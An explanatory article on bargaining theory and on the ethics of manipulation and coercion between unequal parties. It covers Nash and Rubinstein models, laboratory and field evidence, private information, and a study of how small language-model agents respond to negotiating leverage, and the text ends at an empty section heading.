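# Conflict, manipulation and coercion between unequal parties: what theory and multi-agent studies say about resolving disagreements

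## What are bargaining, manipulation and coercion?

Bargaining is a process in which two or more parties try to settle the terms of a deal that could leave all of them better off. They share an interest in reaching an agreement, but their interests conflict over which one. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives house sales, wage rounds, coalition talks, trade treaties and the division of housework between spouses as examples. The parties are seldom equals. One may know more, be able to wait longer, or have the power to hurt the other side. Such inequalities affect who gains most from a deal and sometimes prevent one altogether. They also make manipulation and coercion possible, which philosophers discuss in a separate literature.

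### A sale between 40 and 100

Suppose a seller would accept as little as 40 for a used machine and a buyer would pay up to 100. These figures are their *reservation values*, the worst terms that each would still accept. Any price between them leaves both better off. At 70 each side gains 30; at 45 the seller gains 5 and the buyer 55. Whatever the price, the gains add up to 60, which is the *surplus* that a deal creates over no deal. A negotiation that ends without a deal is an *impasse*, and here it would cost the two parties 60 in total.

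Muthoo judges an outcome by its efficiency and its distribution, and an outcome can do well on one but badly on the other. A price of 99 agreed on the first morning is perfectly efficient but lopsided, while a price of 70 agreed after months of expensive haggling is even but wasteful. The benchmark for waste is the *first-best surplus*, the surplus the parties would realise if they struck every worthwhile deal immediately.

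The terms *outside option* and *disagreement point* are easy to confuse. An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the negotiation for good. If a dealer has made the seller a firm offer of 55, that offer is the seller's outside option. The disagreement point is what each party receives while they have not agreed, or if they never do. Here, the seller keeps running the machine and earning from it, and the buyer keeps renting a replacement.

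The difference affects the price. Suppose the two would settle at 70 without the dealer. The dealer's offer of 55 raises the seller's reservation value, because the seller need not accept less, but the seller cannot use it to push the price above 70. A seller who can get 70 from the buyer will not leave to take 55, and the buyer knows it. If the dealer offered 80, the buyer would have to match it. If the 55 were instead the disagreement point, an even split of the remaining 45 would give a price of 77.5. Economists often treated outside options as disagreement points in this way. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two predictions in the laboratory. The prediction that an outside option matters only if the bargainer would otherwise leave performed well against the conventional one.

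### Where advantage comes from

Better outside options therefore help only past a threshold, while greater patience helps by degrees. Parties can't hold out forever for their favourite price because delay hurts them, and the party it hurts less can hold out for more. In Muthoo's example, a house is worth £50,000 to its owner and £70,000 to the buyer, and a buyer who desperately needs somewhere to live pays a patient owner £69,000. Parties can also prepare in advance to be more patient. A union can build up a strike fund, and a firm can build up stock. Muthoo cites Margaret Thatcher's government, which had the British Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before it faced the miners. He also infers that poor countries get the smaller share of the gains from trade agreements because they are typically more eager to sign. He deduces this from the model and offers no trade data for it.

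A party can also make delay worse for the other side, and its advantage then starts to come from its ability to do harm as well as from its patience. Suppose the buyer of the machine can shut off the electricity to the seller's workshop. This makes the seller's position without a deal worse, so a seller who would have held out for 40 may now take 20, even though the machine is the same and the buyer's alternatives are no better.

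The remaining source of advantage is better information or skill. *Private information* is something relevant to the deal that only one party knows, such as whether the machine being sold is sound. Having it can hurt the seller, because a buyer who suspects a fault may refuse to pay the price of a good machine even when the machine is good. Skill includes the ability to make proposals and to resist them. Muthoo suggests that education improves the deals married women get partly because it gives them the confidence to haggle, though he offers little evidence for this.

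One of these advantages can override another. In Muthoo's account of marriage, a wife who suffers less than her husband from quarrels and non-cooperation does well as long as divorce is unattractive to both. If the husband's prospects outside the marriage become good enough, his threat to leave determines the terms and her greater endurance no longer helps her. Muthoo also argues that a party has more bargaining power if it minds risk less or has made a *commitment*, a binding restriction on its own later choices that the other party can see.

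### Persuasion, deception, manipulation, coercion

Suppose the buyer wants the machine for 45. The buyer can show the seller a genuine engineer's report of a worn bearing. This is *persuasion*, which gives the seller a reason to accept. Forging the report would be *deception*, which works by causing a false belief. The buyer might also say only true things but keep the conversation on the bearing, so that the seller never thinks to ask what similar machines sell for. This is *manipulation* through attention, which steers a choice by exploiting or bypassing the chooser's judgment. Finally, the buyer can threaten to cut off the electricity. This is *coercion*, which changes the seller's incentives by attaching a penalty to refusal.

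Deception is the clearest case of manipulation. The lines between manipulation and rational persuasion or coercion are harder to draw. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, situates manipulation among these three and finds that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) groups most existing definitions into three families. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often because it stays hidden. But people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and both are obvious to the person being influenced. The second treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle, for instance, holds that norms apply to beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of those norms. Attention falls short when someone dwells on what matters less to the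 choice. This account fits the worn bearing example well, but it fits nagging badly. The third treats manipulation as pressure, as when a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. Most of its proponents claim only that some manipulation takes this form.

For bargaining, a distinction by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz is more useful than any of the full definitions. Coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation leaves the options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". By this distinction, the doctor's displeasure is mild coercion because it attaches a penalty to refusing. A surgeon who mentions an operation's 90% survival rate but not its 10% death rate doesn't change the patient's options. Philosophers still dispute whether this is wrong, but if it is, it is manipulation.

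Some tactics are both manipulative and coercive. A buyer who threatens to cut off the electricity but has no access to the supply deceives the seller about the consequences of refusing. According to *Coercion* (2026), an ethics-course handout on Robert Nozick's essay of the same name, a successful bluff still coerces its target, even though the target was free to refuse.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

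Most later work on coercion starts from "Coercion", a 1969 paper by the American philosopher Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. P wants to keep Q from doing something, and tells Q that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than refraining. Q finds this credible and refrains, partly to make that consequence less likely. Here, as in bargaining theory, a *credible threat* is one that the target has reason to believe the other party would carry out. On Nozick's analysis, a threat that the target defies is only attempted coercion, but some philosophers define coercion by the technique, whether or not it succeeds. Failed threats matter when assessing the harm threats do, because the threatener must decide whether to carry out the threat after the target refuses.

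It is harder to distinguish a threat from an ordinary offer, because in both P proposes to do one thing if Q complies and another if Q does not. A robber could say "Your money or your life", and so could a drug company. The difference depends on a *baseline*, the course of events against which Q's situation counts as better or worse. A proposal is a threat if the outcome Q likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it is not. "Sell at 45 or I leave" is an offer, though a stingy one, because a seller who refuses still has a machine worth 40. "Sell at 45 or I wreck the machine" is a threat, because refusal leaves the seller with nothing. A seller might take 45 in either case, so nobody could tell from the price alone which proposal the buyer had made.

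Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but his own best-known case shows a problem with this definition. A slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to omit the next beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, because the slave can only gain by it, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires, because nobody should be beating the slave. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

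Michael Gorr questioned that solution, asking why preferences should decide the matter only when the baselines diverge. If they always decided it, though, a power company that cuts off customers who do not pay would be making a coercive threat, since the customers would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer used the moral baseline throughout: a proposal threatens someone if it would leave them worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces them if they also have no reasonable choice except to give in. This handles the slave case, but Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, illustrates a problem with it. When a police officer says "drop the gun or I will shoot", the threat is legitimate, yet most people would still call it coercive. The expected course of events is also an unreliable baseline, even where nobody has a grievance. *Coercion* (2026),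 a handout from the same ethics course, reports Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

Bargaining models do not settle this dispute. Their disagreement point is a prediction of what each party will get without a deal, which in the slave case includes the beating. Avoiding the beating would therefore count as part of the surplus that the parties divide. The model may predict the outcome correctly, but that would not show whether the owner was entitled to that starting position.

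A party may also create the baseline from which it then bargains. David Zimmerman imagined a destitute person on an island and an employer who offers work for a pittance. If the employer has prevented anyone from building boats, Zimmerman regards the offer as coercive, because it should be compared with the person's situation without that interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement over whether the offer is coercive may be largely verbal, since the coercion lies in preventing people from building boats. In bargaining terms, the employer can pay so little because it has removed the worker's outside option.

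Threats also differ from warnings. An employer who would rather stay open, but vows to close the plant if the workers vote for a union, is making a threat. If the employer would prefer to close after such a vote and says so only to inform the workers, that is a warning. The handout on Nozick marks as disputed the case where the employer would close after a union vote anyway, but announces this to influence the vote. A negotiator who mentions a better offer elsewhere is often in this position.

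### Equilibrium and repeated games

Game theory, the mathematics behind most bargaining models, treats each party's best choice as dependent on what the others choose. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone. It need not be good for anyone, as the *prisoner's dilemma* shows. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect, with these payoffs (A's first):

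| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by defecting whatever B does (5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if B defects), and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 3. In a *repeated game*, the same players play several rounds, and a strategy is a rule that can respond to earlier rounds. If one player defects in the first round for 5 and both defect after that, the one who defected first has 7 after three rounds, compared with 9 if both had cooperated throughout.

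### Kinds of evidence

A proof in game theory shows that its conclusion holds whenever its assumptions do, but it can't show that real negotiators know as much or think as many steps ahead as those assumptions require.

Laboratory experiments with people can test that. The experimenter assigns the values of 40 and 100, so the surplus is known exactly, and pays the volunteers according to the bargain they strike. By randomly varying one feature, such as an outside offer, the experimenter can measure its effect. But the stakes are usually small, the bargainers are often strangers who will not meet again, and no ethics board would let one seriously harm the other.

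Field data, from wage settlements to wars, involve real stakes, but the parties' reservation values are hidden. If a seller would accept 40 and the sale falls through, an analyst cannot readily tell whether the buyer would have paid 100, in which case the parties missed a joint gain of 60, or only 35, in which case there was nothing to gain. Strong parties also tend to differ from weak ones in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute a good price to patience rather than to another difference. Threats are especially hard to study because one that works may leave no trace, while one that fails can end in a well-documented strike or war.

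In a computer tournament, researchers enter strategies as programs, and each program plays the others over many rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. The results are exact and reproducible, but they show how a strategy does against those particular opponents, and a different set of opponents may produce a different winner.

Experiments with AI agents are the newest source of evidence. An *AI agent* is a system built on a language model that acts over several steps. In these experiments, agents mostly negotiate for a *principal*, the person or firm they represent. Researchers can run one negotiation thousands of times, give one side a stronger model or a secret fact, and read every message. The results are direct evidence about the systems tested but weaker evidence about people, because a model trained on negotiation textbooks may reproduce the moves they describe. A result for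 one model under one set of instructions also may not hold for the model that replaces it a few months later.

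## How does unequal power divide a bargain?

When both parties know everything relevant to the deal, including each other's reservation values, alternatives and patience, neither can bluff, but they still have to divide the surplus. In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash listed properties that a reasonable division should have. In 1982 the Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein instead set rules for the haggling and worked out how rational players would behave under them. The two approaches are closely related, though people in experiments often depart from both.

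### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash described each possible agreement by the *utilities* u₁ and u₂ that it gives the parties. These are numbers for how much a party values an outcome, and they also reflect its attitude to risk. The disagreement point gives the parties d₁ and d₂. Nash then required four things of a solution:

- *Efficiency*: no other possible agreement makes one party better off without making the other worse off.
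- *Symmetry*: parties in interchangeable positions gain equally.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the units or the zero point of one party's utility does not change the agreement.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if an agreement that the parties would not have chosen anyway becomes impossible, they still choose the same one.

The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the agreement with the largest product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that disagreement gives each party 0 and this agreement gives each party 1. No possible agreement can then give the two parties more than 2 in total, because otherwise a lottery between it and the 1–1 agreement could achieve a larger product. If every pair of utilities adding up to 2 or less were possible, the parties' positions would be interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency would select 1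 each. Some of those pairs are not possible, but by independence, removing them does not change which agreement is chosen. By scale invariance, undoing the rescaling does not change it either.

For the machine worth 40 to its seller and 100 to its buyer, the rule gives a price of 70 if each party values every extra unit of money equally, because two gains that add up to 60 have the largest product when each is 30. A party that dislikes risk does worse. If two parties divide 100 and the risk-averse one values money by its square root, the product √x × (100 − x) is largest when that party gets x = 33.3. This is the reasoning behind Muthoo's claim that being less averse to risk is a source of power.

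In the lecture notes *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) questions two of Nash's bargaining axioms. Scale invariance does not follow from rationality, and it rules out comparing one person's gain with another's. Independence is natural when one person is choosing but less compelling when two people are bargaining, because a party that loses its best possible outcome may also lose an argument for a good share.

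Without symmetry, the other axioms allow a weighted version that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)ᵃ (u₂ − d₂)¹⁻ᵃ

where a lies between 0 and 1. If a is two thirds and the surplus is 60 in money, party 1 gains 40 and party 2 gains 20. Economists usually call a party 1's bargaining power, but the formula does not explain where that power comes from. An analyst who chooses a after seeing the price can fit any efficient division.

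### Alternating offers

In Rubinstein's model, bargaining power comes from patience. Player 1 proposes a division of 100, and player 2 accepts or rejects it. After each rejection, one period passes and the other player proposes, with no final round. Each player has a *discount factor*, δ₁ or δ₂, which is the value today of receiving 1 a period later. In this example, δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.8, so player 1 is more patient.

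Rubinstein looked for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy remains a best reply at every point the game could reach. This rules out gains from threats that a player would not want to carry out. If the game had only one round, player 1 would demand everything, and player 2 would have nothing to gain by refusing. With two rounds, player 2 could refuse and take all 100 in the second round, which is worth 80 to player 2 today. Player 1 must therefore offer 80 and keeps 20. With three rounds, player 1 would have the last word. Player 2 would have to offer player 1 90 in the second round, leaving 10, and that 10 is worth 8 in the first round. Player 1 offers 8 and keeps 92. Continuing in this way gives the following shares:

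| Rounds allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's share | 100 | 20 | 92 | 34.4 | 86.2 | 44.8 | 71.4 |

The right to make the last offer matters less and less as it recedes into the future. To find the share with no limit, let x be the fraction player 1 keeps when proposing and y the fraction player 2 keeps when proposing. Each proposer offers the other exactly what waiting one period would be worth:

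1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x

Solving the two equations gives the share in Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*:

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, player 1's share is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71%. If the less patient player proposes first, that player keeps about 36% and the patient one gets 64%, so going first adds about 7 percentage points to a player's share. This advantage disappears as the time between offers approaches zero. Player 1's share then approaches r₂ / (r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which delay erodes each player's valuation. With the same impatience as before, that is about 68%. This fraction is also the weight a in Nash's weighted formula, so the players' relative patience can explain the weight. In this limit, two equally patient players split the money evenly, as in Nash's original solution.

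Player 2 accepts the first offer, so no delay occurs, but the losses that delay would cause still determine the split. Real negotiations often drag on, and the usual explanation is private information, which this model leaves out. Crawford also warns that the uniqueness of the equilibrium is a fragile result.

Rubinstein's predictions are more extreme when each round costs a player a fixed sum. If player 1 loses 0.1 per round and player 2 loses 2.5, player 1 gets the whole 100. Each round of delay costs player 2 2.4 more than it costs player 1, and player 1 can use that difference repeatedly until player 2 has nothing left. If the player with the higher cost proposes first, that player keeps only 0.1, the amount the other would lose by waiting one round.

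### Leaving with 40

Suppose two equally patient parties are dividing 100, and one of them could leave and get 40 elsewhere. If the 40 is that party's disagreement payoff, Nash's solution gives that party the 40 plus half of the remaining 60, so the split is 70 to 30.

Rubinstein's game gives a different answer if the party must end the talks to collect the 40. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9. The responder can expect 47.4 even without an alternative, because waiting to make a counter-offer is worth that much. The 40 is therefore too low to change the offer, like the dealer's 55 for the machine. As offers become more frequent, the split approaches 50 to 50, and the other party has to match an alternative only if it is worth more than 50.

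| Value of leaving | Predicted share if it is a disagreement payoff | Predicted share if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

The second column of predictions follows from the *outside-option principle*, which the 1989 experiment by Binmore and colleagues supported. Their result is also consistent with Nash's solution if d₁ and d₂ are what the parties receive while they are still negotiating, because the solution then gives 50 to 50 here.

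### Choosing a threat

So far the disagreement point has been fixed before bargaining begins. In a second paper, from 1953, Nash let the parties choose it. Each party first announces what it will do if there is no agreement. Knowing both threats, each then demands a payoff. If the demands are compatible, the parties receive them. Otherwise, both carry out their threats. The second stage has many equilibria, because neither party can gain by changing its demand once the two demands use up exactly what is available. Nash singled out his own solution by adding slight uncertainty about which demands are compatible and then letting it shrink to zero.

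When utility is money and a deal is worth S in total, his solution gives party 1

(S + d₁ − d₂) / 2

The division depends only on the difference between the disagreement payoffs. A party therefore gains by threatening an action that would lower the other side's payoff more than its own. If the action would lower the threatener's payoff by c and the victim's by h, the threat moves (h − c) / 2 from the victim to the threatener.

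The machine in the earlier example would sell for 70 without threats. Suppose the buyer can cut off the workshop's electricity, which would reduce the machine's worth to the seller from 40 to 20 and cost the buyer 6 in legal fees. This threat lowers the price by (20 − 6) / 2 = 7, to 63. If the seller can answer with a threat that, if carried out, would cost the buyer 10 and the seller 2, the price rises by 4, to 67. Both threats affect the price even though the parties still make a deal and nobody pays the legal fees.

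The buyer's threat alone raises the surplus from 60 to 86, but only because it makes having no deal worse. A large surplus therefore does not always mean that a deal is valuable. Nash's model also assumes that each side must carry out its threat if talks fail. But once talks have failed, the buyer would rather leave the electricity on and save the 6. A seller who expects this can ignore the threat, and the price goes back to 70.

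### Where fairness limits the strong side

The one-round version of alternating offers is the *ultimatum game*, in which one player makes a single offer and both get nothing if the other refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept even the smallest amount. Güth and two co-authors published the first experiment in 1982, as Güth and Kocher (2013) recount in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*. In the experiments that followed, proposers offered far more than the minimum, and responders frequently rejected offers of less than half, according to Zwick and Mak's *Gaming with Fairness*. High offers need not reflect generosity, because a selfish proposer who expects a low offer to fail will also offer more.

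Güth and his colleagues concluded that equilibrium theory loses its predictive power when its implications are socially unacceptable. Binmore's group thought that people use equal division as a rule of thumb in an unfamiliar game and abandon it once they understand their strategic position. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson, 2007), a later experiment with unequal discount factors, supports parts of both views. Learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. To fit how much players' opening proposals changed, the researchers had to add a bias towards refusing unequal offers.

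Fairness does not always protect the weaker side, however. Zwick and Mak compare two sets of experiments in which delay could cost one player more than the other. Weg and colleagues (1990) had pairs divide 60 Israeli shekels that lost value with each round. Rubinstein's formula gives the first proposer 91% when the discount factors are 0.90 for the first proposer and 0.50 for the other player, 60% when both are 0.67, and 18% when the 0.90 and 0.50 are swapped. The average final offers to first proposers ranked in the opposite order, and a model of equal payoffs fitted the results much better than the formula did. Rapoport and colleagues (1990) used a similar design with 30 shekels, but charged each player a fixed sum per round, for example 0.1 for one and 2.5 for the other. With experience, the low-cost players generally got the extreme shares that Rubinstein predicts.

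Zwick and Mak suggest that the difference comes from what the weak player can achieve by refusing. When delay shrinks the money being divided, a player who keeps refusing drives both shares towards zero, which eventually makes them equal. When each player instead pays a fixed amount for delay, each refusal costs the weak player more than the strong one and widens the gap.

An experiment by Weg and Zwick (1994) fits this explanation. Pairs of players divided $20, and each round cost one player $2.00 and the other $0.10. In some pairs, players could quit, which left both with nothing except the costs they had already run up. The option to quit is worthless to a player who cares only about money, so it should not affect the outcome. But by the third time they played, low-cost players who moved first got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games without the quit option and in none of the games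 with it. The high-cost player quit in only 4 of 108 games. This result is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the outside-option principle, because an alternative worth nothing protected the high-cost player. It makes sense if the low-cost player expects the high-cost player to give up a small amount of money to avoid a very unequal deal.

People are less willing to reject an unequal offer when rejecting it costs them more. Zwick and Chen (1999) varied the cost of each rejection for both sides in bargaining over 50 Hong Kong dollars. The players with the higher cost sometimes made counter-offers that would leave them worse off than the offer they had just rejected. They did this more often when rejecting cost them less and cost the other side more. As they gained experience, they made fewer such counter-offers, while the low-cost players did not reduce their opening demands, so the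 weaker side was learning to accept an unequal split.

Zwick and Mak add that people tolerate advantages a bargainer brings to the bargain, such as low costs, more readily than advantages the rules create, such as the right to make the only offer. They compare this with basketball, where nobody objects to a taller team but everyone would object to a court that slopes in one team's favour. They devised these explanations to fit existing results, so the experiments above do not test them independently. Bargainers also bring their own patience, yet the players in the discounting experiment refused to reward it. The weak side's ability to retaliate therefore seems to matter more than where the advantage came from.

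Ideas of fairness can also prevent a deal. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, which Crawford reviews, pairs divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of a personal prize, typically $5 for one player and $20 for the other. Nash's solution is scale-invariant, so it predicts 50 tickets each whatever the prizes are. When both players knew both prizes, the player with the $5 prize often asked for more than half and got it. The average agreement was roughly 65 to 35, about halfway between an even split and the 80 to 20 split that would have equalized expected winnings.

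Across these experiments, between 8% and 33% of negotiations ended in impasse, although everyone knew which divisions were possible and that no deal meant no tickets. Neither Nash's solution nor Rubinstein's equilibrium allows for this. Impasses were especially common when both players knew enough to appeal to more than one standard of fairness. Crawford treats bargaining as partly a coordination problem, in which the players can agree only if they expect the same division. Here, one player could reasonably expect equal tickets while the other expected equal winnings.

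### Leverage in AI negotiations

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents respond to unequal power. The agents bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, which left a surplus of $10,000 to divide. Four small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, each played both buyer and seller. In an earlier part of the study with no difference in power, human pairs settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint between the two limits, while all four models agreed on prices that favoured the buyer.

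The researchers then varied power through the wording of the prompts. A strong seller owned a house in high demand and had no reason to hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell in a recession, come what may. A strong buyer was an investor with several alternatives. A weak buyer had young children, a spouse pressing for a house and no other leads. The price limits stayed the same. When the prompts also described the house and recent sales nearby, the median prices, in thousands of dollars, were:

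| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that language models bargaining over a house largely ignored leverage. In all four cases, the seller got the whole surplus with GPT-4.1-nano, and the buyer got it with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4.1-mini, a weak buyer paid more than a strong one, as expected, but weak and strong sellers got the same price. With o4-mini, the weak seller got $8,700 more than the strong one. When the details of the house were left out, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini both settled at $225,000, whichever side was strong.

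The prompts make that conclusion less certain. They gave both strong and weak buyers a target price of $225,000, and most of the buyer agents opened there, so what looks like a fixed bias may partly be agents following an instruction. The weak parties were supposed to be in a hurry, but delay did not shrink the surplus or penalize either agent. In Rubinstein's model, impatience matters only because delay leaves a party worse off. The strong buyer's alternatives were described only as "around the same price", so an agent could not work out whether they were good enough to affect the deal. None of this explains why o4-mini rewarded the weaker seller, though.

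The researchers collected no human data for the unequal scenarios, so it is unclear how far people would have moved the price in response to the same wording. Their claim that negotiating ability does not improve with better models is broad, given that they tested only four small models. Each model also bargained only with itself, so the prices do not show what happens when one side has the better agent.

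## How does private information block or tilt a deal?

In the models of Nash and Rubinstein, the seller of the machine knows that the buyer would pay up to 100, and the buyer knows that the seller would accept 40. In most real sales, each side knows only its own figure and has a reason to misstate it. Suppose the two report their reservation values and trade at the midpoint. Honest reports give a price of 70, but if the buyer reports 80 instead, the price falls to 60. The seller can raise the price by reporting more than 40. Either side can also do this without lying, by holding out for a better price.

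With a surplus of 60, the buyer and seller can both exaggerate a little and still trade. If the buyer valued the machine at only 60, the surplus would be 20, and they would fail to trade if the buyer offered 45 and the seller asked for 50.

### The price of honesty

In 1983 the American economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can rule out such losses under fairly ordinary conditions. One seller and one buyer bargain over a single indivisible good. Each knows its own value for the good but not the other's. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a known range. The ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile. Both parties are neutral towards risk. No procedure can then meet all four of these requirements:

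- The good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Each party does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does so too.
- Neither party, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- The procedure needs no money from outside.

The theorem also covers ordinary haggling, even though nobody reports a value there as the second requirement assumes. A neutral go-between could ask both parties for their values and then haggle for them exactly as they would have. Neither would gain by misleading the go-between, so for every equilibrium of a haggling procedure, there is a procedure with honest reports that gives the same results.

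The requirements conflict because honesty is expensive. Suppose each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer with a value of 0.60 can pretend that it is 0.59. This buyer then trades as often and on the same terms as a real 0.59 buyer, but gains an extra 0.01 from each trade. To keep the 0.60 buyer honest, the procedure must offer that much more for the truth. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a buyer with value x trades with probability x, because that is the chance that the seller's value is lower. Adding up these extra gains from 0 to v gives the least that a buyer with value v must expect:

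∫₀ᵛ x dx = v²/2

Averaged over all buyers, this comes to 1/6. Sellers must also expect 1/6 on average, by the same argument. For both sides to be honest, they must therefore expect a combined 1/3 on average, but the trades create an average surplus of only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6.

One scheme gets both parties to report honestly, but it requires outside money. The buyer pays whatever value the seller reports, and the seller receives whatever value the buyer reports. Neither party can improve its own price by misreporting, so both may as well tell the truth. For the machine, the buyer would pay 40 and the seller would receive 100, so a sponsor would have to supply the remaining 60.

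Private information need not prevent a deal when the ranges of possible values don't overlap. If everyone knows that the seller's value is below 50 and the buyer's is above 50, they can trade at 50 without reporting their values. Private information may still delay the deal or affect its price.

### Sealed offers

The theorem does not quantify how much the parties must lose. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, also in 1983, analysed a procedure in which the buyer and the seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they do not trade.

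Suppose again that the buyer's value b and the seller's value s are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A higher bid makes a trade more likely but raises the price of trades that would have happened anyway. The seller faces the opposite trade-off. In one equilibrium, the two sides balance these effects by choosing:

bid = (2/3)b + 1/12 and ask = (2/3)s + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only if the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's value s by at least 1/4. On a scale from 0 to 100, a machine worth 40 to its seller and 100 to its buyer sells for 63.3, with a bid of 75 and an ask of 51.7. If the machine is worth only 60 to the buyer, the bid drops to 48.3, which is below the ask, so there is no sale and the parties lose a surplus of 20.

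To find the average loss, let d be the difference b − s. Small positive differences are more common than large ones, with a density of 1 − d. Trading whenever d is positive would produce an expected surplus of

∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6

Trading only when d is at least 1/4 produces

∫ from 1/4 to 1 of d(1 − d) dd = 9/64

The parties therefore realise about 84% of the first-best surplus. They miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can do better in this case without outside money. The same rules also have worse equilibria, including one that realises only 75% of the first-best surplus, in which both parties name a price of 1/2 whenever trading at that price would not lose them money.

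### What waiting reveals

When bargaining takes several rounds, refusing an offer can convey information that words cannot. Suppose the seller of the machine, who would accept as little as 40, makes all the offers. The buyer values the machine at 100 with 60% probability and at 70 otherwise. Each round of delay makes any gain worth 30% less to both parties.

The seller gains more on average by asking for 79 and dropping to 70 only after a refusal than by asking for 70 immediately, which guarantees a gain of 30. The buyer with a value of 100 gains 21 by paying 79 now. Waiting for the lower price would gain it 30, which is also worth 21 today, so this buyer may as well accept. The buyer with a value of 70 refuses. The seller's expected gain is 0.6 × 39 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 30 = 31.8.

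Economists call this *screening*. Any buyer could claim to value the machine at 70, so the claim would prove nothing, but refusing 79 is costly enough to be convincing. The low-value buyer gets the machine a round late, which shrinks the surplus of 30 by 9. Delay can reveal patience in a similar way, because a party that loses little by waiting may refuse offers that an impatient one would take.

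Screening works less well when offers follow one another quickly. If waiting a round reduced a buyer's gain by only 1%, a buyer who valued the good at 100 and expected a price of 70 in the next round would pay no more than 70.30 now. This is the idea behind the *Coase conjecture*, which the economist Ronald Coase proposed for a monopolist that can keep cutting its price.

### How people manage

People who can talk often do better than the theory allows. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) had pairs play the sealed-offer game in silence, after exchanging written messages, or after talking face to face. Pairs that communicated realised more of the surplus than both the silent pairs and the theoretical maximum. Many of them agreed on a single price that both would write down. A price chosen without regard to the values would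 realise at most 75% of the surplus in the uniform example, so the conversations probably also helped pairs find a price that suited both. The theorem assumes that people take every opportunity to gain from a false report, which these volunteers evidently did not do.

Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether a failed deal was worth making. Larsen (2021), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 270,000 attempted sales at wholesale used-car auctions. When the highest bid falls short of the seller's secret reserve price, the seller and the highest bidder can exchange offers. Larsen used the bids, the reserve prices and the offers each side accepted or refused to estimate a range for how much buyers and sellers valued the cars. He estimated that 17% to 24% of trades failed even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, and that these failures lost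 12% to 23% of the available surplus.

In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) examined more than 25 million eBay listings that invited offers. About a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as models without private information predict. Most of the others ended in delayed agreement or impasse, which private information can explain. But buyers and sellers also preferred to split the difference between the last two offers, which existing models did not predict.

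Freyberger and Larsen (2021), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimated that for the median product on eBay, 43% of negotiations in which the buyer valued the item more than the seller ended without a deal. That is close to the 44% in the sealed-offer example, but eBay's rules and users differ enough that the match is probably a coincidence. A failed negotiation also matters less on eBay if the buyer can find the same item in another listing.

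### AI agents and costly delay

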